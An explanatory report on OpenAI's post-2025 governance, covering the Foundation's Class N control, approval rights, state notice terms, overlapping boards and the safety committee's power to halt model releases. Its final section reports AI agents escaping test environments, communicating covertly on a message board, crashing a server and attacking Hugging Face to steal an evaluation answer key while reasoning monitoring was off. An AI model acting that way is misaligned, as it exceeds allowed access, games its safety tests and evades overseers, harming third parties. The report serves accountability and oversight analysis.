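The Foundation's power over the board comes from a special class of shares, OpenAI Class N stock. Under paragraph 2 of the memorandum, the Foundation controls the company for as long as it holds this stock, and only the Foundation's board can decide to give the stock up. The paragraph sets no expiry date and gives investors no way to force the Foundation to give up the stock.

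The Foundation's ordinary stock is a separate holding. When the restructuring closed, OpenAI reported that the Foundation owned 26 percent of the company, worth about $130 billion. Microsoft owned roughly 27 percent, and current and former employees and other investors the remaining 47 percent. The Foundation also holds a warrant, which entitles it to more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) reported that, at the end of 2025, the Foundation's stock was worth about $140.2 billion and its rights to further shares about $26.8 billion.

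Ordinary stock carries no right to appoint directors while the Foundation holds Class N. Microsoft owned slightly more of the company than the Foundation but appoints no directors. Orson Aguilar and Bracy (2026) point out in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* that the Foundation could sell its whole 26 percent and still choose the board. Both belong to EyesOnOpenAI, the coalition behind the 2025 California petition. They presented the point as a warning to investors, who would be buying into a company whose controller must put a charitable mission ahead of the share price. Their coalition asked the US Securities and Exchange Commission to pause OpenAI's planned listing or attach conditions to it until the company disclosed such risks.

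Aguilar and Bracy describe Class N as a single share, which fits the certificate's total of 17,870,000,001 authorized shares of common stock. The one share above 17,870,000,000 is probably the Class N share.

### Who can remove a director

Paragraph 2 gives the Foundation the "sole power and authority" to appoint directors and, separately, "the power and authority" to remove them, so "sole" applies only to appointments. The Delaware Department of Justice kept this distinction in its press release, but other accounts missed it. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* applied "sole" to removal as well, and Cozen O'Connor's *CA and DE AGs Secure Safety and Oversight Commitments*, a law firm's note, called both powers exclusive. Obsolete made the same mistake in the article in which it published the certificate.

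Not For Private Gain reads Article V of the certificate as also letting stockholders remove a director by a two-thirds vote, though they cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. Delaware's default rule would have reserved removal without cause to the Class N stock, so giving this power to OpenAI's investors was a choice.

The stockholders' power to remove directors would have been hard to use at first. If each share has one vote, the stockholders other than the Foundation had 74 percent of the votes at closing and needed about 67 percent to remove a director. To do so over the Foundation's objection, holders of about 90 percent of their shares, including Microsoft, would have had to agree. The Foundation's economic stake therefore matters to control. If the Foundation sold its ordinary stock, it would still appoint every director, but two-thirds of the investors'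 votes, rather than about 90 percent, would be enough to remove some of them.

OpenAI Group's board had eight members at closing, so investors who assembled the votes and wanted to punish caution could remove two directors in a year. The Foundation would fill both seats and could choose equally cautious replacements. A removed director who also sat on the Foundation's board would keep that seat and could vote on the replacement. Investors can therefore use their power to put pressure on individual directors, but it is a poor way to take over the company.

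The restructuring made it harder to dismiss the chief executive. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026), an item in an e-commerce newsletter, reported that the October 2025 bylaws require a two-thirds vote of the company's non-employee directors for dismissal. Previously, a simple majority of the nonprofit's board was enough. The analysis came from David Schizer, a Columbia law professor who was Elon Musk's expert witness at trial.

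At closing the company had seven non-employee directors, so dismissing Altman required five of their votes, and any three of them could block it. The Foundation could get around such a minority by replacing directors. If four of the seven wanted Altman to go, they would be one vote short at the company. But if Zico Kolter, who sat only on the Foundation's board, agreed with them, the five would be a majority of that board's nine directors. If the Foundation's board acts by simple majority, they could replace one of the three holdouts with someone who would supply the fifth vote. This would take an extra step and probably some time, which could give opponents a chance to respond. In November 2023, staff and investors got the board's decision to dismiss Altman reversed in five days.

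### What the company cannot do without the Foundation

Paragraph 7 of the memorandum lists six actions that OpenAI Group cannot take without the Foundation's prior written approval. It quotes most of them from the certificate, so those requirements do not depend only on the memorandum with California.

| Act that needs approval | What the approval prevents |
|---|---|
| Amending the Corporate Governance Guidelines | The company's directors loosening their own internal rules |
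| Amending Article III, which states the mission | The company adopting an easier or more profitable purpose |
| Selling the company or its material assets | The business passing out of the Foundation's control, whole or in parts |
| Issuing more Class N stock | Another holder sharing the power to appoint directors |
| Creating other stock that votes on the election of directors | Investors gaining that vote through a new class or through new rights for existing shares |
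| Changing the certificate or bylaws in a way that disproportionately harms Class N | The company emptying Class N of its rights while leaving the stock in place |

The last approval also covers changes made "by way of merger or otherwise". Without those words, OpenAI Group might try to avoid the approval by merging with a shell company whose charter gave Class N fewer rights. The word "disproportionately" leaves more room for argument. A bylaw that made it harder for the board to reach decisions would weaken the directors the Foundation appoints, but the company could reply that the bylaw treated all stockholders alike.

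Under an exception to the fifth approval, OpenAI Group can issue Class B common stock to pay for acquisitions, and can authorize more of it, without asking the Foundation. The exception is odd because it would be unnecessary if Class B had no vote of any kind on the election of directors, yet the Foundation has the sole power to appoint them. Class B may have a vote that takes effect only if the Foundation gives up Class N, or the drafters may have had the removal vote in mind. If Class B does vote on removals, every acquisition paid for in Class B stock makes it slightly easier for investors to remove a director.

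The list does not include hiring a chief executive, borrowing money or launching a product. The Foundation mostly influences those decisions through the directors it picks, although its Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model. A stock market listing is not on the list either. It would need the Foundation's approval if it involved a change that singled out Class N, but the six items do not clearly cover a listing that left Class N unchanged.

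Paragraph 13 requires the company to give the Foundation, free of charge, the staff, research and AI models it reasonably needs for its mission. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. Anthropic's trustees are in a weaker position, because Anthropic makes the first decision about whether it can refuse their requests for information.

### The state's 21 days

An approval right lets the Foundation stop a transaction. California's attorney general has only a right to hear about some transactions in advance. Under paragraph 19, the Foundation must give the state at least 21 days' written notice before it consents to any of four things:

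- a change of control of OpenAI Group
- a change to the company's mission
- an amendment that ends the Foundation's sole right to appoint directors or materially reduces the rights of Class N
- a move of either headquarters out of California

If a larger technology company agreed to buy OpenAI Group, for instance, the Foundation could block the sale. If it wanted to accept, the attorney general would have three weeks to study the deal. He could try to talk the Foundation out of it or go to court, but the memorandum gives him no power to forbid the sale himself.

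Each notice must contain all the material facts, and the state can treat an incomplete one as not filed, so OpenAI cannot start the 21-day period with a vague letter. The attorney general can hire outside experts at the Foundation's reasonable expense. The state also meets twice a year with members of a Foundation committee and every quarter with senior people from the company. Not For Private Gain reads Delaware's Statement as containing the same 21-day rule, although the Delaware Department of Justice's press release mentions only "advance notice".

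The notice list is shorter than the approval list. Under paragraph 19, the Foundation could approve new governance guidelines, or the sale of a valuable division that did not change who controlled the company, without giving California's attorney general advance notice. The paragraph does not explicitly mention surrendering the Class N stock, but a surrender would almost certainly change who controlled the company, so the attorney general would have a good argument that the Foundation owed him notice.

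In return for these terms, California agreed not to object to the restructuring. Aguilar and Bracy overstate this when they write that Attorney General Bonta "approved" it. His promise depended on the Foundation's board approving the deal, on OpenAI having omitted no material facts, and on no material change making its information out of date. Paragraph 22 also records that the state relied on the deal being financially fair or reasonable to the Foundation. In the final paragraph, Bonta states that he relied solely on information that OpenAI had declared accurate, and he reserves all his rights.

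These clauses protect the state if OpenAI misled it. They also limit what the memorandum proves about the facts, because Bonta did not vouch for OpenAI's valuation or its account of its own structure. The paragraph gives no end date for the condition about material changes. The condition was probably meant to cover only the short period before closing, since a fast-growing AI company changes materially every few months.

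### Two boards with the same people

The Foundation's power to appoint the company's board would be a stronger check if different people sat on the two boards. At closing, every Foundation director except Kolter also joined the board of OpenAI Group, so when the Foundation reviews the company's directors, nearly all of its own directors are reviewing themselves. OpenAI explained that it wanted to "avoid fragmented governance". Separate boards do have a drawback, since a Foundation board that knew the business only from reports might learn of a product launch from social media, as two directors did with ChatGPT in 2022.

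Both states asked for limited separation between the Foundation's board and the company's. The chair of the safety committee must sit only on the Foundation's board, though he can attend all meetings of the company's board and its committees as an observer. Within a year, at least one more Foundation director had to be someone who did not sit on the company's board. The Foundation met this requirement in September 2026 by appointing Paul Christiano, one of Anthropic's first trustees, which brought the number of Foundation directors without a company seat to two out of 11, according to *OpenAI Report Card* (2026).

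Directors who serve on both boards must take annual training about their separate duties. Outside lawyers and the chief compliance officer of OpenAI Group conduct the training, so the company helps train the directors who oversee it.

The memorandum also requires most of the company's directors to be independent. Three of the board's committees must have only independent members: audit and risk, compensation, and nominating and governance. An independent director cannot be an employee or manager, or have a relationship or interest that could compromise their judgment. The company's own board decides who meets this test.

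Obsolete showed that this decision could determine whether the company board had an independent majority. Altman fails the test because he is an employee. Three other directors, Bret Taylor, Adebayo Ogunlesi and Adam D'Angelo, run businesses that are customers of OpenAI or could gain from its commercial activity, according to the watchdog project OpenAI Files. If those ties disqualified them, only four of the eight directors at closing would have been independent. OpenAI counted all three as independent. It may be right about some of them, since a customer relationship can be too small to affect anyone's judgment, but the directors themselves and their colleagues made the decision.

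Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee who helped organize Not For Private Gain, thought the overlap significantly undermined the Foundation's power to hire and fire. Another former employee, Todor Markov, was more hopeful, noting that the Foundation's directors still owe a legal duty to the mission, which gives the attorneys general a continuing way to enforce it. These views are compatible, since the duty gives a state official grounds to act after a bad decision, but an independent board might have prevented the decision.

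Not For Private Gain makes a more worrying argument in a footnote. If most Foundation directors are loyal mainly to the company, the power to appoint the company's board mainly protects them against large stockholders such as Microsoft. Class N would then work much like the founders' shares at other technology firms, keeping the current leaders in control. The documents do not rule this out, because the Foundation has the same votes whether its directors care more about the mission or about their own positions.

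### How critics judged the result

Not For Private Gain, which had led the campaign to keep nonprofit control, called the final terms "a substantial improvement" on the December 2024 plan. The nonprofit now appoints the directors and keeps a veto over safety decisions, and both states can supervise how it uses those powers. The group still considered the restructuring contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission, because the nonprofit had managed the whole business before.

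Some of the group's remaining objections were about scope. The company's directors must consider only the mission when they decide on safety and security, but they can weigh investors' interests on everything else, including lobbying. The group also worried that the warrant rewards speed, because it pays out only if the shares rise tenfold within a set time. The Foundation's directors would not personally receive that money, but a board hoping to give away hundreds of billions of dollars might still find it hard to recommend a delay.

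The nonprofit also lost its special role in deciding what happens to AGI. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology had previously excluded AGI. Fortune reported that under the new deal, an independent panel of experts verifies any claim to have reached AGI, and Microsoft keeps access to OpenAI's models until 2032 even if they qualify. In 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*, an interview about the restructuring, Tyler Whitmer of Not For Private Gain called the loss of exclusive nonprofit control over AGI "poignant". He still thought the attorneys general had won major concessions compared with the "flagrant misappropriation" OpenAI first proposed.

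Obsolete also described the governance terms as a relative win, but the removal of OpenAI's profit caps as an enormous loss for the nonprofit. It cited the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who argued that the value of control alone should have entitled the nonprofit to 20 to 40 percent of the company, before any payment for profits above the old caps. That argument would have been strongest against the December plan, which would have ended nonprofit control altogether. It is harder to say what the Foundation should have received for giving up day-to-day management while keeping the power to appoint the board.

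By September 2026, with a stock market listing in prospect, Not For Private Gain (2026) asked OpenAI to confirm that the Foundation's Class N powers and the safety committee's contractual rights would survive a listing. Under the 2025 terms, the company cannot remove Class N's rights unless the Foundation agrees. The danger is that the Foundation's board might agree, perhaps because bankers said that investors would pay more for shares in a conventionally governed company. California would have 21 days' notice of such an amendment.

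### Who appoints the Foundation's board

The Foundation's directors still choose one another. *Non-profit motives*, a 2023 magazine article, described the board as answerable only to itself, and the 2025 memorandum did not change this. The memorandum requires some Foundation directors to stay off the company's board, but it does not let the state, the staff or the public choose any of the Foundation's directors.

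The law paper *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (2026) criticizes this kind of arrangement from the investors' side. It calls people who can override investors on society's behalf "agents without principals", because society cannot instruct or dismiss them, and warns that they may end up working against their own mission. Public advocates have a similar complaint about the Foundation, but they fear that its directors will be too friendly to investors.

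The paper suggests this risk can explain why Anthropic let a supermajority of investors dismiss its trustees. OpenAI's stockholders have no equivalent power over the Foundation. With two-thirds of the votes, they can remove a few of the company's directors each year, but the Foundation's board chooses the replacements.

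## The OpenAI committee that can halt a model release

The OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can order the company to hold back a model, which is a quicker way to stop a launch than choosing directors. The committee started in 2024 as an advisory group with no power to stop a launch.

### From advice to authority

OpenAI (2024) announced the committee on 28 May 2024, shortly after starting to train its next major model. Directors Bret Taylor, Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Sam Altman led it, and the other members were five senior employees, including the chief scientist and the head of security. Counting Altman, six of the nine members worked for the company whose practices they were reviewing. Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had run US Cyber Command, became the tenth member in June.

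The committee had 90 days to examine OpenAI's safeguards and make recommendations to the full board. One of the changes that followed was new authority for the committee itself, which the board set out in a written consent dated 15 September 2024. OpenAI announced the change the next day in *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024).

Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. The other members were D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman. Altman, Taylor and all the employees had left the committee. The committee could now delay a release until the company had dealt with any safety concerns. It would oversee launches "along with the full board", which left unclear whether the four members could delay a launch that the other directors wanted.

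The written consent would probably answer that question, but OpenAI has not published it. Its full title, given in the California memorandum, includes the word "unanimous", and Altman was a director at the time, so he must have signed it and agreed to a committee that could overrule him.

### What the states secured

In October 2025 OpenAI agreed with the California Attorney General (2025) that the committee would remain part of the nonprofit and keep the powers in the written consent. One of these powers, quoted in paragraph 9 of their memorandum, is "overseeing and reviewing the safety and security processes and practices" of the nonprofit and the companies it controls as they develop and deploy models. Delaware secured matching terms. In an interview for O'Brien's *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (2025), Kolter said the agreements largely confirmed the authority his committee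 already had.

Keeping that authority required a new contract, probably because the restructuring gave OpenAI Group its own board. Before that, the nonprofit managed the business, so a committee of its board could give the business orders. Now the committee belongs to another corporation's board, and by default it has no say in running OpenAI Group. Paragraph 9 requires the Foundation and OpenAI Group to sign a contract that gives the committee an "effective approval right" over the company's actions relating to safety and security.

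Paragraph 11 confirms a second power, to require safety measures "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems". The difference between approving and halting matters when the committee cannot agree. A two-two split among its four original members would stop a launch that needed the committee's approval, but not one that could go ahead unless the committee ordered a halt.

Outsiders cannot tell which rule applies to a particular launch. The approval right must be "consistent with current practice", meaning practice before the restructuring, which OpenAI has not described in detail. Kolter told O'Brien that the committee could "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met", and later testified that it had formally requested two delays. A request is weaker than the power to "require" in paragraph 11, though he may have been describing an order politely.

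The committee can halt a release even where "the applicable risk thresholds" would allow it. OpenAI sets such thresholds in its Preparedness Framework, its policy for rating models' dangerous capabilities and deciding what safeguards they need. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, for example, rated the Astra model "Critical" for cybersecurity in September 2026, meaning that with the right tools and access, Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

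Managers cannot defeat a halt by showing that the model falls below a threshold in the framework. This is useful because company employees wrote the framework, and it covers only the dangers they thought of. The committee can act on a danger that has no threshold.

### The chair and the other members

Because Kolter, as chair, cannot be a director of OpenAI Group, he owes no duty to the company's stockholders as a director, and they cannot use their two-thirds vote to remove him. Paragraph 10 lets him observe the company's board and committee meetings. It also entitles him to all the information the directors regularly get, and anything else they get about AI safety and security.

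This right gives Kolter the same information as the directors, but no more. If managers keep a failed safety test from the directors, paragraph 10 does not entitle him to see it.

In October 2025, the other three members sat on both boards and could outvote Kolter by an ordinary majority. Paul Christiano joined the committee in September 2026 and, like Kolter, sits only on the Foundation's board. He wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. Unless another member has left, directors who sit on both boards still hold three of the five seats.

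The memorandum requires members of the company's audit committee to be independent, but not members of the Safety and Security Committee. This could matter in D'Angelo's case. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, he owns part of Cerebras, a chip company that signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI about two months after the memorandum. The contract gives him a financial reason to want OpenAI to keep growing, though not a stake in any particular launch.

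### Safety decisions without the stockholders' money

Paragraph 8 requires OpenAI Group's certificate of incorporation to make the company's directors consider only the mission when they deal with safety and security issues. They may not consider the stockholders' financial interests "or any other interest". The same rule covers everything the committee's members do in that role, so a director who sits on both boards should apply the same test on each.

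The states obtained only part of what Not For Private Gain requested in May 2025. The Flaw's *Fiduciary Duties, Public Benefit, and Profits* explains that, on matters other than safety and security, OpenAI's directors still balance the mission against stockholders' interests.

Suppose OpenAI Group finishes a model that it expects to bring in $300 million a month. The company's testers find that the model would give little help to someone trying to make a biological weapon, and they rate it below the threshold. An outside laboratory repeats some of the tests and disagrees. A study that might settle the question would take three months and cost $900 million in sales.

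The directors of an ordinary PBC could weigh the $900 million against the risk and either launch the model or wait. Delaware's safe harbor would probably protect either decision. Given the same evidence, OpenAI Group's directors would have fewer permissible reasons to launch.

| Reason to launch now | Ordinary PBC | OpenAI Group, on a safety issue |
|---|---|---|
| Stockholders would miss out on $900 million in sales | Allowed | Not allowed |
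| The company's testers think the risk is small | Allowed | Allowed |
| The model would speed up medical research | Allowed | Allowed, as a benefit to humanity |
| The sales would pay for more safety research | Allowed | Unclear |
| A less careful competitor would win the customers | Allowed | Unclear |

The last two are unclear because money can also serve the mission. OpenAI has long argued that it needs to be at the cutting edge to have any influence, and staying there is expensive. Read literally, paragraph 8 excludes the stockholders' interest in the $900 million but not the good the company could do with it, so a board that wanted to launch could probably find a permissible reason.

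The mission gives directors even more discretion because it does not mention safety. One critic, Ebrahim, told Fortune that this omission would make it hard to hold the two boards accountable for safety. He is probably right about directors who sincerely believe that an early launch would help people. But if a board's minutes showed that it had accepted a known danger to protect the share price, it would have broken the rule regardless of the mission's wording.

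In the example, the committee could still halt the model after the directors had decided to launch it, even though the company's testers had rated it below the threshold.

The mission-only rule is fairly hard to remove. It is in Article III of the certificate, according to Not For Private Gain, and amending that article requires the Foundation's written approval. The Foundation could argue that it didn't owe California the 21 days' notice required for a change of mission, because deleting the rule would leave the mission unchanged. California would have a good reply, since OpenAI promised that the certificate would contain the rule.

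### Who could overrule the committee

The memorandum does not specify who appoints or removes the committee's members. A Delaware board normally chooses the members of its own committees, so the Foundation's board can presumably replace them by majority vote, unless the unpublished written consent provides otherwise.

If so, the committee depends on directors who are not on it. At closing, the Foundation had eight directors, four of them on the committee, so the other four could not have outvoted it. By September 2026 it had 11 directors. If the only change to the committee was Christiano's arrival, the six directors outside it, including Altman, were a majority. If all five committee members voted to halt a model that the other six directors wanted to launch, those six could replace them with people who would approve the launch.

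Kolter's position is not secure either. Paragraph 10 made him chair when the restructuring closed but does not require the Foundation to keep him. Its board could choose another chair, as long as that person did not sit on the company's board.

Paragraph 11 requires the Foundation to notify California's attorney general before it makes any material change to the committee's authority. A change of mission or a sale of control requires 21 days' notice, but this paragraph sets no minimum period, so the Foundation could perhaps comply by sending a letter the day before. The Foundation could probably replace the committee's members without giving notice, because their successors would have the same authority.

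The directors would still owe a legal duty to the mission, and replacing the committee to get a dangerous model released would clearly breach it. A state official would then have grounds to sue, but the model might already be on sale by the time a court ruled.

The approval contract is another weak point. Not For Private Gain reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had disclosed nothing about it, not even whether it was still in force. The two organizations that signed the contract have nearly the same directors, who could agree to weaken it. The company must "promptly" give California a copy of the contract and any material amendment, so the state might see an amendment only after it took effect. The memorandum also covers a separate contract to supply the Foundation with staff and research, which the company can't end without the Foundation's written consent. It contains no similar protection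 for the approval contract, though the contract itself may.

### What counts as a safety issue

Both the mission-only rule and the approval right depend on whether an issue concerns safety and security. The memorandum does not define that phrase or name anyone to settle disagreements about it, though it does name someone to decide other questions, such as whether a director is independent.

Kolter told O'Brien that the committee was concerned with "the entire swath of safety and security issues", from bioweapons and cyberattacks to the effects of chatbots on people's mental health. His broad view doesn't bind OpenAI, which has not published its own definition of safety and security.

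In practice, managers probably decide first whether a launch raises a safety issue, because they know about the plan before the committee does. If they treat the launch as routine, the committee may never consider it. But the mission-only rule covers everything the committee's members do in that role, so the committee can argue that an issue becomes a safety issue once it takes the issue up. This is an inference from paragraph 8, and the contract may contain a narrower test.

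The committee's power is harder to apply to OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon than to a model launch. Not For Private Gain asked whether the committee had reviewed the agreement, since such a contract can affect how a customer uses a model without changing the model. Staffing decisions raise a similar problem. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that the company had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks, which OpenAI disputes. Disbanding such a team could weaken the evidence the committee relies on, yet managers could describe it as an ordinary reorganization.

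### How the committee learns of a danger

The committee needs to know that something is wrong before it can decide to halt a release. In its September 2024 announcement, OpenAI promised that company leaders would brief the committee on safety evaluations before major releases. The committee would also receive regular reports on OpenAI's models before and after launch and have regular contact with the safety and security teams. That contact lets members hear from people below top management, though these people are still company employees.

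The committee's members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that they had any staff of their own. The Foundation could use its right to the company's staff and research to ask, for instance, for ten engineers to run tests for the committee. The memorandum gives the Foundation a good basis for such a request but does not require it to make one.

Relying on managers' briefings is risky even when the managers are honest, because they may not know about a danger and so can't report it. Before OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI platform, in July 2026, the company missed or failed to act on several signs that the models were breaking out of their test environments, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

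Employees can also write to the committee directly. Three safety researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, did so in October 2026, a week after OpenAI dismissed them. Their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, warned that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. It gives one side of a dispute with the company, but if they are right about the fear, the committee has lost some of its best chances of hearing what managers have missed or left out.

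Outside testers could give the committee more independent information. In November 2026, OpenAI began letting four organizations assess its models and safeguards from inside the company (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*). Their findings will help the committee if they reach it without first passing through managers who can soften them.

### Models that OpenAI uses but has not released

AI companies use their most capable models internally before selling them, and a model can do harm at that stage. OpenAI was still testing the models that broke into Hugging Face's systems, so the power to halt only public releases could not have prevented the break-in.

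The text supports a broader power, though not conclusively. The committee's oversight in paragraph 9 covers "model development and deployment", and its approval right covers the company's actions relating to safety and security "as described above". On a natural reading, the company would need approval to start using a risky model internally. OpenAI's use of the word "deployment" elsewhere supports this reading. The Preparedness Framework in force when OpenAI signed the memorandum applied to internally deployed models, and OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, treats internal and external deployment as two stages of a model's life.

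Paragraph 11 is narrower. The strongest measure it mentions is halting a "release", which ordinarily means making a model available to people outside the company. The committee could probably use this paragraph to require lesser measures for an internal model, such as closer monitoring or a more secure test environment.

The committee's power to stop a training run is the most doubtful. Training is part of "development", so the committee can review how the company does it, but a company could argue that ending a run goes further than halting a release. OpenAI has shown that a pause is practical. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the company said it had paused two weeks of training and was keeping its largest planned run on hold. Whether the committee could have ordered that pause over the managers' objections depends on the unpublished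 contract.

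## OpenAI's first year under its commitments, October 2025 to December 2026

By early December 2026, OpenAI had operated under its promises to California and Delaware for just over thirteen months. Outsiders can use public records to check some of those promises, such as those about who sits on each board, but they can't check others, such as the promise to meet regularly with the attorneys general, because there is no public record of them being kept.

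### Who sits on the two boards

The OpenAI Foundation's board grew from eight directors to 11 between June and September 2026. OpenAI listed the first eight on its website in June. In July the Foundation added two bankers, David Vélez and Robin Vince, to its own board and the company's. Paul Christiano joined the Foundation's board on 9 September.

| Foundation director | Main role or business tie | Company's board | Safety and Security Committee |
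|---|---|---|---|
| Bret Taylor (chair) | Runs Sierra, an OpenAI partner | Yes | No |
| Sam Altman | OpenAI's chief executive | Yes | No |
| Adam D'Angelo | Owns part of Cerebras, an OpenAI supplier | Yes | Yes |
| Sue Desmond-Hellmann | Former head of the Gates Foundation | Yes | No |
| Paul Nakasone | Retired general | Yes | Yes |
| Adebayo Ogunlesi | Infrastructure investor | Yes | No |
| Nicole Seligman | Lawyer and former Sony executive | Yes | Yes |
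| David Vélez | Runs the digital bank Nubank, an OpenAI customer | Yes | No |
| Robin Vince | Runs the bank BNY, an OpenAI customer | Yes | No |
| Zico Kolter | Carnegie Mellon professor | Observer | Chair |
| Paul Christiano | AI safety researcher | Observer | Yes |

The last column assumes that nobody left the committee when Christiano joined. Before July, seven of the Foundation's eight directors also sat on the company's board. That became nine of ten when the two bankers joined both boards, and nine of eleven when Christiano joined only the Foundation's.

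Christiano's appointment met the deadline for a second Foundation-only director with seven weeks to spare. *OpenAI Report Card*, which critics published that autumn, dismisses the appointment as looking like a "PR move" during an uproar over safety. Public relations may partly explain the appointment, but the Foundation picked someone unlikely to reassure the public. In the statement he published that day, Christiano put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control over AI at 4 percent within a year and 15 percent within three. He added that his decision to join was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices.

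Christiano is a non-voting observer on the company's board, so he can hear its directors discuss a launch. He still advises the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government office that evaluates advanced models. According to the OpenAI Foundation, he takes no part in the center's work on OpenAI or in any of its model evaluations.

OpenAI also promised that most of the company's directors would be independent, but the two bankers on the board made this harder to assess. Not For Private Gain noted that both run companies that are important enough customers for OpenAI to profile on its website. If such a business tie disqualified someone, only three of the nine directors, Desmond-Hellmann, Nakasone and Seligman, would count as independent. But a large bank that buys software from OpenAI has no obvious reason to want the company to take risks. Taylor's and D'Angelo's ties are more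 troubling, because their companies could gain from OpenAI's growth.

### What outsiders could verify

Not For Private Gain went through 20 commitments in September 2026, shortly before Christiano's appointment, and gave a verdict on each.

| Verdict | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant | 5 | California headquarters, the Foundation's Class N stock, the committee's power to halt releases |
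| Presumed compliant | 8 | The committee's approval contract, meetings with the attorneys general, directors' training |
| Partially compliant | 1 | Reducing risks to teenagers |
| Uncertain | 1 | Governance guidelines and three committees of independent directors |
| Potentially noncompliant | 3 | The mission-only rule for safety decisions, resources for the Foundation, an independent majority |
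| Too early to judge | 2 | A second Foundation-only director, an annual mission report |

The "presumed compliant" group is the largest. For most of the commitments in it, the only evidence of compliance is that nobody outside OpenAI has seen a breach. The committee's unpublished approval contract is one example.

"Potentially noncompliant" is also a weaker finding than it sounds. OpenAI kept its promise to put the mission-only rule in the company's certificate of incorporation, but Not For Private Gain doubts that the company follows it in practice, because OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment in July and attacked another company. A failure that serious is a reason to ask how the directors made their decisions, but it does not show that they put stockholders' financial interests ahead of safety, or even that they knew enough to make a decision.

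The doubt about the Foundation's resources has better support. The Foundation has hired staff to make grants, but Not For Private Gain could find none hired to oversee the company. According to Inside Philanthropy, the Foundation began looking for an executive director in March 2026 and had not named one by mid-year, although it had hired a chief financial officer and a director of operations.

At the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit, Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". He was answering a question about whether the nonprofit had its own safety researchers, so he may have meant only that the company does the daily safety work. Still, "grantmaking organization" is a strange description of a body whose committee can halt a release. In September the Foundation described its role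 more fully, writing that the committee governs safety and security practices across all of OpenAI.

### The critics' report card

*OpenAI Report Card*, which appeared about a year after the agreements, is harsher. It names no author, but EyesOnOpenAI, the coalition behind the 2025 California petition, probably wrote it. The card links to documents on the same file host as the coalition's letter to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of stock markets. The coalition has more than 60 member groups, according to the Economic Security Project, and from the start it opposed the structure that the card grades.

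The card's verdict on nonprofit control is that OpenAI met the minimum requirements but not the intent. The first part rests on documents, and anyone can check it by counting the directors. The second part is a judgment about what the states wanted, and the text of the agreements only partly supports it. The states could have demanded two separate boards, but they asked only that two Foundation directors hold no seat on the company's board.

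The card also accuses OpenAI's leaders of self-dealing, relying largely on exhibits from Musk's case. Altman holds more than $2 billion in personal stakes in about nine companies that do business with OpenAI. The largest stake the card describes, worth about $1.7 billion, is in Helion Energy, and OpenAI has been in talks to buy power from the company. Altman, D'Angelo and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, all own shares in Cerebras. These holdings are well documented and give the independent directors a lot to check, but they do not prove that the contracts were bad for OpenAI or that the owners took part in approving them. Ten state attorneys general have asked the SEC to look into Altman's dealings before OpenAI goes public, and a House committee is also investigating.

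The card's least reliable verdict is that OpenAI removed safety from its mission and has since dismantled safety teams. OpenAI dropped the word "safely" from its tax return, but that did not change the charity's legal purpose. Not For Private Gain, which is critical of the restructuring, marked OpenAI "compliant" on keeping its mission unchanged. The card counts four dissolved teams, but according to its longer text they were dissolved over roughly two years, so some of this happened before the agreements. OpenAI disputes the most recent case.

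The card also wrongly states that the California memorandum requires the Foundation to staff its safety committee properly. The memorandum puts the duty on the company, which owes it only to the Foundation as a whole.

Neither OpenAI nor the Foundation appears to have responded publicly to the card. The closest thing to a reply came earlier, when the Foundation announced Christiano's appointment and wrote that its governance is stronger with people "prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions".

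### The safety committee and the escaped agents

Kolter's sworn testimony of 12 May 2026 is the best evidence that the committee has used its power, and is much stronger than a company announcement. He said that the committee had formally requested two delays, that its questions had held up other models "many other times", and that nobody had pushed back. But the public does not know which models he meant or how long the delays lasted. The lack of resistance could mean that managers respect the committee, or that its requests had never disrupted their plans much.

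According to Not For Private Gain, AI agents inside OpenAI had started communicating on an improvised message board by that day. OpenAI was testing them in separate closed environments and had not meant them to be in contact. A team noticed the messages in May but did not grasp their importance. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to a test of the models' hacking skills and advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and three days later OpenAI patched it and resumed the tests.

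About 700 agents then attacked Hugging Face, stole its internal credentials and copied private code. A group of state attorneys general wrote in *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026) that the agents were trying to get an answer key to cheat on their own safety evaluation. OpenAI took a week to realize its models were responsible.

As far as outsiders know, employees made all of these decisions. Nobody has shown that the committee heard about the message board, the warning of 27 June or the crash. OpenAI has acknowledged that its software for monitoring the models' reasoning was not running on these tests, so managers may not have known enough to warn the committee.

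After the attack, OpenAI said that the committee would oversee the investigation. OpenAI also paused some training, but announced the pause as the company's own decision. It restarted its largest training run on 28 August. In early September it released Astra, a model whose hacking abilities it rated "Critical". OpenAI had promised to update its safety policy for models at that level, but had not done so when Not For Private Gain published its review shortly before the release. The old policy, from April 2025, did not mention that the committee could halt a release.

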